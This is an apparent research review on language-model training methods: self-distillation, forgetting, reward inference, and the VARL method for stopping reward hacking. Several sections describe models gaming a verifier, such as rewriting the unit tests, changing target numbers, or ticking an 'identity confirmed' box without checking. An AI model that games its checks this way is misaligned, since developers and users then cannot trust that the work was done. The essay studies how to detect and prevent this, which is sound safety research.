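On-policy training needs something to correct the model's own responses. DAgger uses an expert, and reward inference uses a scoring function. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Shenfeld and colleagues introduced in January 2026, uses the model itself. A large language model can often learn from an example in its prompt without any change to its parameters, and SDFT turns this temporary learning into permanent learning:

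1. The model receives a prompt and writes a response. In this role it is the student.
2. Another copy of the model, the teacher, receives the same prompt together with its demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own way.
3. The teacher doesn't write a response. At each point in the student's response, it gives a probability for every possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities at those points towards the teacher's.
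5. The teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's, and the process continues with more prompts.

The teacher starts with the same parameters as the student, so its only advantage is the demonstration. That advantage can be large. On a task of choosing the right software tool, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration and 100% with the matching demonstration in its prompt.

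Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well a model learns new facts from Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The model trained with SDFT answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% for plain imitation. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, the scores were 98% and 80%.

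However, the two methods had different information. Plain imitation trained on questions and answers, while SDFT's teacher also saw the source article. Strict accuracy was 80% for plain imitation, compared with 75% for SDFT when its teacher saw only the article and less than 75% when its teacher saw only the answer. The comparison therefore provides little evidence that on-policy training makes better use of the same demonstrations.

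The tests on skills are fairer, because the teacher saw only the demonstration. SDFT outscored plain imitation on chemistry questions (70.2% to 66.2%), tool use (70.6% to 63.2%) and medical questions (40.2% to 35.5%). The advantage persisted when the models had up to 128 attempts at each question, so SDFT did more than raise the probability of answers the model could already give.

To test whether on-policy training mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues used the same teacher offline on the tool-use task. In one version, the student imitated responses written by the teacher. In another, it matched the teacher's probabilities on a fixed set of those responses. Both did better than imitating the original demonstrations, but neither did as well as SDFT. This is the most direct evidence here that on-policy training improves performance on a new task, though it comes from only one.

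SDFT also needs a capable model. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than plain imitation at 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. Smaller models learn less from an example in the prompt, which makes them poor teachers. SDFT also took about 2.5 times as much computation as plain imitation and four times as long.

The student can pick up habits that make sense only for the teacher. For example, it sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text" when it had been given no text.

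Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from flawed demonstrations to future work, but a simple calculation suggests how SDFT would handle them. Suppose the teacher discloses an address 2% of the time after seeing an agent refuse and 60% of the time after seeing an agent disclose. If 95% of the demonstrations are refusals and the student learns the teacher's average probabilities, it will disclose $0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 4.9\%$ of the time, compared with 5% for the agents. If the teacher discloses only 20% of the time after seeing a disclosure, the student's rate falls to 2.9%. SDFT can therefore leave out an error that the model already recognizes, whereas reward inference tends to override the model's judgement.

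### Keeping what the model already knew

Fine-tuning on one task can damage abilities that a model learned earlier, including its training to refuse harmful requests. The evidence for on-policy training is strongest here. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and measured how their accuracy changed on others. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the changes in percentage points were:

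| Training task | Imitation: gain on the task | Imitation: average loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain on the task | Reinforcement learning: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means the model improved. Removing the KL penalty made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. A simpler reinforcement learning algorithm learned less but also forgot little. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the benefit to on-policy training.

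The responses don't have to come from the latest version of the model. Chen and colleagues had Qwen models imitate their own correct responses, generating a new set at the start of each pass through the data. This prevented most of the forgetting, whereas imitating correct responses generated once by the original model did not.

All these methods used a verifier to identify correct responses. An inferred reward may be wrong, so training on it could still do damage that these experiments wouldn't reveal.

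In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own responses (on-policy) or because it also penalizes bad responses, which plain imitation doesn't use. They compared four objectives on chemistry questions, covering each combination of on-policy or offline training with or without bad examples. Models trained with either on-policy method forgot less than those trained with either offline method, and the bad examples made little difference.

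The explanation in *RL's Razor* is that on-policy training tends to find the solution closest to the original model. Suppose the original assistant responds to a stranger asking for an address by refusing briefly 45% of the time, refusing with a long explanation 5% of the time, and disclosing it 50% of the time. If training keeps only the assistant's own refusals, 90% of its responses will be brief refusals and 10% long ones, a KL divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ from the original. If it instead learns to imitate the company's agents, who always give the long explanation, the divergence is $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$. Both methods stop the disclosures, but imitation changes the assistant much more. The paper proves that reinforcement learning converges to the closest correct policy in a simplified setting where every response is either right or wrong.

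If closeness is what matters, plain imitation should also cause little forgetting when its demonstrations are close to what the model would have written. *RL's Razor* confirmed this on a small image-classification task where the closest labels that were all correct could be calculated. Imitating those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Imitating the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also preserved old abilities about as well as reinforcement learning itself. On-policy training may therefore help mainly by producing suitable training text, which plain imitation can then use.

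Chen and colleagues found that a model's KL divergence from its starting point only moderately predicted how much it forgot, with a correlation of 0.52. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general knowledge, it stayed closer to its starting point if it imitated its own original responses than if it imitated a larger model. But it lost 34.6 points on other tasks when imitating itself, compared with 28.9 when imitating the larger model.

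It is less clear whether safety training survives. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests, one of them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. But they report only an average over the five tests outside the training task, so the 3.4-point loss in the table could reflect a small loss on each test or a 17-point loss on one safety test. *RL's Razor* uses general benchmarks.

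The closest measure in the SDFT experiments is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Training on tool use lowered the score from 47.9 to 37.5 with plain imitation, but only to 47.3 with SDFT. On-policy training would probably also preserve refusals better. But a model that stays close to the original also keeps its faults, such as a tendency to believe callers who claim to be relatives.

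### Gains without new responses

Wulfmeier and colleagues' results are the main evidence against attributing everything to on-policy training. Their offline method, a form of inverse soft Q-learning that trains only on the demonstrations, minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\lambda\big(v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\, v(s')\big)^2 - \log \pi(a \mid s)\Big],$$

where $v(s)$ estimates the value of what lies ahead from state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added term. The last part is plain imitation. The expression inside the square has the same form as Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards compatible with a policy. The added term therefore penalizes large inferred rewards, so training favours policies that small rewards can explain.

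The method needs no extra network for $v$. Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score. Adding the same number to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so that number has no effect on plain imitation. Wulfmeier and colleagues use it to represent $v$.

On English-to-German translation, the offline method raised the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 32.34 to 34.63. Mixing in some of the model's own translations gave a score of about 34.5. Each figure is for the setting that did best on separate validation data. On school mathematics problems, using the model's own responses made responses more varied but barely improved accuracy. Most of the gain over plain imitation therefore didn't require on-policy training.

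The gain may have come from the added term preventing overfitting rather than from recovering the demonstrators' goal. With the smallest summarization datasets, plain imitation got worse as training continued, while the offline method didn't. The form of the term matters, since rewarding the imitator for more random output didn't produce the same robustness. But a penalty can help even if the reward it contains is wrong.

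Wulfmeier and colleagues tested whether the reward gave higher scores to better responses. On summaries of forum posts from the TLDR dataset, its correlation with ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary, was 0.64, compared with −0.05 for plain imitation. But the version that scored 0.64 trained partly on the model's own responses, and the team found that such data were important for consistent correlations across tasks. So on-policy data seem to have mattered for the quality of the reward, even though they added little to accuracy. On the mathematics problems, the correlation was only 0.17 even with those data.

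The figure for plain imitation may also understate what the model learned. The test compares scores across prompts. Without discounting, the score for a whole response is $\log \pi(y \mid x) + v(x)$, and plain imitation never trains $v(x)$. Its arbitrary value for each prompt could hide a real tendency to prefer better summaries. Comparing several responses to the same prompt would avoid this problem.

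### A reward by another name

SDFT does without a separate reward model, but Shenfeld and colleagues show that it can be described as reward inference. Its implicit reward for a response $y$, given a demonstration $c$, is

$$r(x, y, c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

A response gets a positive reward if seeing the demonstration makes it more likely. Suppose a student discloses 20% of the time, and its teacher, having seen an agent refuse, discloses 2% of the time. A disclosure then has a reward of $\ln(0.02/0.2) \approx -2.3$ and a refusal has a reward of $\ln(0.98/0.8) \approx 0.2$. On average, a reinforcement learning step on this reward is the same as a step that reduces the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. But SDFT worked best with the divergence in the opposite direction, for which this equivalence doesn't hold.

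The formula closely resembles the reward from an ideal classifier, with the teacher in place of the demonstrator. Like a refitted classifier's reward, it becomes flat when the student matches the teacher at the end of training.

The dispute over whether reward inference or on-policy training explains SDFT's success is partly about words, because almost any target for a policy can be rewritten as a reward. The practical question is whether a method produces a scoring function that a developer can use separately from the demonstrations. SDFT's reward depends on having a relevant demonstration for each prompt. If the transcripts contain no requests from doctors, the company has no matching demonstration to show the teacher. A separate reward model can still score a reply to a doctor, although the transcripts don't guarantee that the score will be right. The safety argument for reward inference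 relies on that ability, and SDFT's success is not evidence for it.

### An experiment to separate them

There is good evidence that on-policy training accounts for most of the reduction in forgetting, at least in models with up to 8 billion parameters, although imitating suitable text can reduce forgetting about as much. The evidence that it accounts for most of the gains on the new task is weaker. SDFT's offline comparison supports this, but Wulfmeier and colleagues found gains with offline training, and generating more of the model's own responses barely helped in Swamy and colleagues' experiments. On-policy training can also fail if the reward is poor, as it did on Qwen in PARED's experiments when the reward was a simple average of helpfulness and harmlessness scores. These experiments don't settle whether on-policy training accounts for most of the gains in safety on unfamiliar requests.

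A better test would vary the source of the responses and the source of the judgements independently. The support company could train four assistants from the same model and transcripts. Two would learn from the judgements of a reward model inferred from the transcripts, and two from those of an SDFT teacher. Within each pair, one assistant would train on responses it had just written and the other on responses saved from a different model. Both judges would choose the better of two responses, so that all four assistants could use the same training algorithm and number of updates. A fifth assistant, trained by plain imitation and sampled at several temperatures, would be the baseline.

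The model should have at least 7 billion parameters, since SDFT did worse than imitation at 3 billion. Each version would need several training runs. Before training, the company would remove all requests from doctors and add some wrongful disclosures to supposed spouses. Afterwards it would measure, and report separately, how often each assistant disclosed data to doctors and to supposed spouses, how often it wrongly refused customers their own records, and whether it still refused harmful requests that the original model had refused.

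If on-policy training is what matters, the two assistants that trained on their own responses should do best, whichever judge they had. If the inferred reward matters, the two assistants trained with it should do best, including the one that trained on saved responses, and their advantage should be greatest on the requests from doctors. Or the two may help only in combination, for instance because a reward model is most useful for correcting mistakes that the current assistant makes.

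The company could then repeat the experiment with fifty-step tasks, once with software that lets the assistant undo its actions and once with software that doesn't. If compounding errors explain the benefit of on-policy training, that benefit should be larger when the assistant can undo its mistakes.

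## Using demonstrations to restrain a flawed reward

In the methods discussed so far, the whole reward is inferred from demonstrations. For some tasks, developers also have a verifier, such as unit tests that check whether code works. Models can sometimes pass the check without doing the task, and demonstrations can help because they show what honest work looks like. The clearest measured safety benefit of an inferred reward comes from combining it with a verifier that the model can cheat.

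For example, the support company's software might count a call as handled properly if someone ticked "identity confirmed" before opening the customer's file. If an assistant trained only on this check can tick the box itself, it may learn to do so without asking the caller anything.

### A test that the model can edit

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small version of this problem in *Countdown-Code*. The model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 56 from 2, 29 and 54 as 54/2 + 29. It returns two files, one with its answer and one with the test, so it can either solve the problem or rewrite the test to accept anything. The researchers check the arithmetic separately, so they know exactly how often a model cheats.

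Khalifa and colleagues collected demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In 1.2% of these, o4-mini had cheated, as it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. When they trained eight models by reinforcement learning on the test result, without the demonstrations, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then had the other six imitate the demonstrations before reinforcement learning. These models started reinforcement learning with a cheating rate near zero, but several began to cheat within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of problems, while Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat.

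The share of bad demonstrations also affects how often the model cheats. With 2,000 demonstrations, Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19% when 5% of them showed cheating, and at around 50% when 10% or 20% did. Cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that involved cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The model often cheated by writing the expected answers into the code.

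A model trained by imitation can therefore rarely cheat and still have learned a way to cheat that later training amplifies. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning after imitation can't assume that a low cheating rate measured between the two stages will stay low.

### Multiplying the two rewards

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tried to prevent this with a method called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). It repeats these steps:

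1. The model writes eight responses to each prompt.
2. The verifier checks them. A response that fails gets a reward of 0.
3. A response that passes gets the discriminator's score, the estimated probability that it is a demonstration.
4. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average for its prompt.
5. The discriminator trains again on demonstrations and on the model's passing responses.

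In symbols, the reward is

$$R(x, y) = V(x, y)\, D(x, \phi(y)),$$

where $V$ is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails, $D$ is the discriminator's score, and $\phi$ selects the part of the response that the discriminator sees.

To see why the rewards should be multiplied, suppose the discriminator gives honest attempts a score of 0.6, right or wrong, and responses with an edited test a score of 0.02:

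| Response | Verifier | Discriminator | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Edited test | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

A model that can solve 20% of the problems earns an average of 0.8 under the sum by trying honestly, and 1.02 by cheating. Under the product, it earns 0.12 by trying honestly and 0.02 by cheating. Honest attempts would earn more under the sum only once the model could solve more than 42% of the problems, and a model that has switched to cheating gets no practice at solving them.

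Giving the discriminator more weight in the sum could fix this example, but the weight needed depends on how often the model succeeds and how well the discriminator detects cheating, and both change during training. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise finds that, for weighted sums of two rewards, no single cautious weight is safe in every case it considers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a sum also failed for a search agent, and that giving the secondary rewards only when the answer was correct fixed the problem. That fix requires a reliable measure of correctness. VARL's verifier is unreliable, so it matters more here that the product also does the reverse, cancelling the reward for passing the verifier when the discriminator score is low.

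Damani and colleagues compared the sum with the product. The product did much better on Countdown-Code, but the choice made little difference on a bug-fixing task, where looking like a human fix conflicts less with passing the tests.

The form of the discriminator's reward also matters. Sun and van der Schaar's version, $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, is negative whenever $D$ is below one half. A correct answer with $D = 0.2$ would earn about −1.4, while a wrong answer would earn 0, so the model could get a higher reward by failing the test. Using $D$ itself avoids this because it always lies between 0 and 1.

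### Results on Countdown-Code

Damani and colleagues used 15,000 training problems and demonstrations from o4-mini, 10% of which cheated. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the demonstrations, then trained copies of it with different rewards. They measured cheating as the gap between the responses' pass rate on the test file the model returned and their pass rate on the original test file.

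When trained on the verifier alone, the model cheated more than 96% of the time, whether the KL penalty weight was 0, 0.001 or 0.01. VARL reduced cheating to about 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as the accuracy from training on the original test, which the model couldn't edit.

This is a large safety gain over verifier training, but not over plain imitation, because the imitator also cheated little. The imitator lacked accuracy, as did a model trained on the discriminator's reward without the verifier, which also cheated little. So inferring a reward made the model no more honest than imitation did, but in VARL it let the model gain the accuracy that verifier training is supposed to provide without learning to cheat.

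Simpler remedies can also work when the developer knows what cheating looks like. Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating demonstrations before imitation and then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same editable test. Cheating stayed near zero and true accuracy reached about 78%, the best result of any remedy they tried. Reducing the reward whenever a response cheated also worked. In this task, comparing the files before and after each response is enough to detect cheating. Telling the model not to touch the test worked badly, and the stricter of two such instructions reduced true accuracy to zero.

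The two papers used different models and amounts of contamination, so their accuracy figures aren't comparable. VARL's potential advantage is that nobody has to describe the cheating in advance. Testing VARL on a kind of cheating that a file comparison can't detect would show how much this helps.

### Why the KL penalty missed the cheating

Here the KL penalty's reference model was the imitator. Damani and colleagues say the penalty failed because it works token by token, while cheating is a property of the whole response. A cheating response can reuse most of the imitator's wording and differ only where it changes the test. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that when models are rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answer, a KL penalty favours changing a few tokens at the end over changing the reasoning throughout.

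The penalty can be too small to prevent cheating. Suppose the imitator edits the test in 1% of its responses. The KL divergence from the imitator of a model that always edits the test can be as low as $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty is then 0.046. If the model could solve 20% of the problems without cheating, cheating every time raises its average verifier reward by 0.8, about 17 times the penalty.

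Measuring the divergence over whole responses wouldn't help, because the token-level terms already add up to the same total. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes the equivalent point that, for chatbots that give a single reply, penalizing changes in actions is the same as penalizing changes in outcomes.

The two penalties differ for agents that act over many steps. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of insulin dosing, small changes to each dose led to very unhealthy glucose levels. A KL penalty on actions produced a policy slightly worse than the starting one. A penalty on the situations the policy reached, estimated with a discriminator, reduced the shortfall in true reward by about a third. A support assistant that handles fifty-step disputes could drift similarly.

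A KL penalty also does little to stop a model from narrowing its behaviour to something the reference model already does occasionally. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this in *ARMOR*, where models trained on mathematics with a reliable verifier settled on a few shortcuts that didn't generalize. Penalty weights of up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, and a weight of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. Damani and colleagues used weights of at most 0.01 on Countdown-Code, so a stronger penalty might have reduced cheating there, but it might also have stopped the model from improving.

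VARL's discriminator reduces the reward much more than the KL penalty does. If 10% of the demonstrations cheat and the model has come to cheat every time, an ideal discriminator gives cheating a score of $0.1/(0.1 + 1) \approx 0.09$. The model therefore loses 91% of the reward for passing, compared with less than 5% in the KL penalty example above.

The discriminator can do this because it has information that the verifier lacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no method using only the verifier's verdicts and the model's own outputs can guarantee less cheating without risking correct answers. Two tasks can produce identical training records even though the responses that cheat in one are correct in the other. Demonstrations can distinguish the two tasks, but so can audits, in which someone checks a sample of the responses that passed. In a small language-model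 experiment by Moya and colleagues, 99.4% of responses passed after ordinary verifier training, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the passing responses and using the results in training raised correctness to 95.2%.

### What the discriminator can see

In Countdown-Code, the discriminator received both returned files but not the model's reasoning, and an edited test is easy to detect. If it had received only the solution file, it would have had no direct way to detect that the test had changed. Similarly, a reward model given only support transcripts can't determine whether an agent checked a caller's identity.

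Measurements of cheating can also miss some of it. When Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B without imitation, it changed the target number to one it could reach instead of editing the test. Running the model's solution file against the original test would not detect this unless the evaluation also restored the original target. The demonstrations mostly lead models to edit the test, so undetected changes to the target probably don't explain VARL's result, but they matter for anyone who adapts the method.

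Showing the discriminator more of the output can make training less steady. Damani and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to write stories, replacing the unit tests with a language model's preference between Llama's story and a human's. When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, the feature that PARED's policy exploited, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated widely. Replacing each story with a short description of its plot, characters and style made training steadier. The model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the preference alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.

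In the bug-fixing experiment, the discriminator received the finished code. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as human programmers'. Training with the verifier alone gave similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs. Small edits are easier for a person to review, which is a modest safety benefit. Otherwise, these two experiments are mainly about quality and style.

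On Countdown-Code, VARL's cheating rate rose briefly around step 30 before falling back to near zero, probably because the discriminator learned to penalize cheating only after it became common. To keep training stable, Damani and colleagues trained the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps, drew half of its model-written examples from a store of older responses, and paused its updates whenever it became too accurate. They say this reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. Even a brief rise in cheating could matter if a company released the model at that point.

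### If most demonstrators cheated

Distribution matching copies bad demonstrations along with good ones, so the discriminator can restrain cheating only if few of the demonstrations contain it. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) proposes a method that can recover the good behaviour from a mixture, but it assumes that more than half of the demonstrations are good.

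Adding a verifier that can be cheated makes this worse, because cheating always passes and honest attempts sometimes fail. Let $c$ be the share of demonstrations that cheat, $h$ the share of the model's passing responses that cheat, and $s$ the model's success rate when it tries honestly. With an ideal discriminator, cheating and honesty pay equally when

$$\frac{c}{c + h} = s\,\frac{1 - c}{(1 - c) + (1 - h)}.$$

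The left side is the reward for cheating, and the right side is the average reward for an honest attempt. If the model solves 60% of the problems it attempts honestly and 10% of the demonstrations cheat, the two sides are equal when the model cheats in about 14% of all its responses. If 60% of the demonstrations cheat, they are equal when it cheats in about 74%. In both cases the model cheats more often than its demonstrators did.

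VARL's measured rate of about 1% is far below the 14% that this calculation predicts. This may be because the store of older responses kept examples of cheating from the early rise, so the discriminator could go on treating cheating as a sign of the model's own work after the model had mostly stopped. The cheating in the demonstrations may also have been mainly on hard problems, which would let the discriminator penalize cheating on the others. Damani and colleagues didn't test either explanation. They also used only one level of contamination, so their result doesn't show how many bad demonstrations VARL can tolerate.

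If most of the support company's agents tick "identity confirmed" without asking, the discriminator will score that as good practice. It would also score a disclosure to a supposed spouse as good practice if most agents made that mistake. The company could check how common such shortcuts are by auditing a sample of calls before training. It could also repeat the Countdown-Code experiment with cheating in 10%, 30% and 60% of the demonstrations, with and without the store of older responses, to learn how much cheating the method can withstand.
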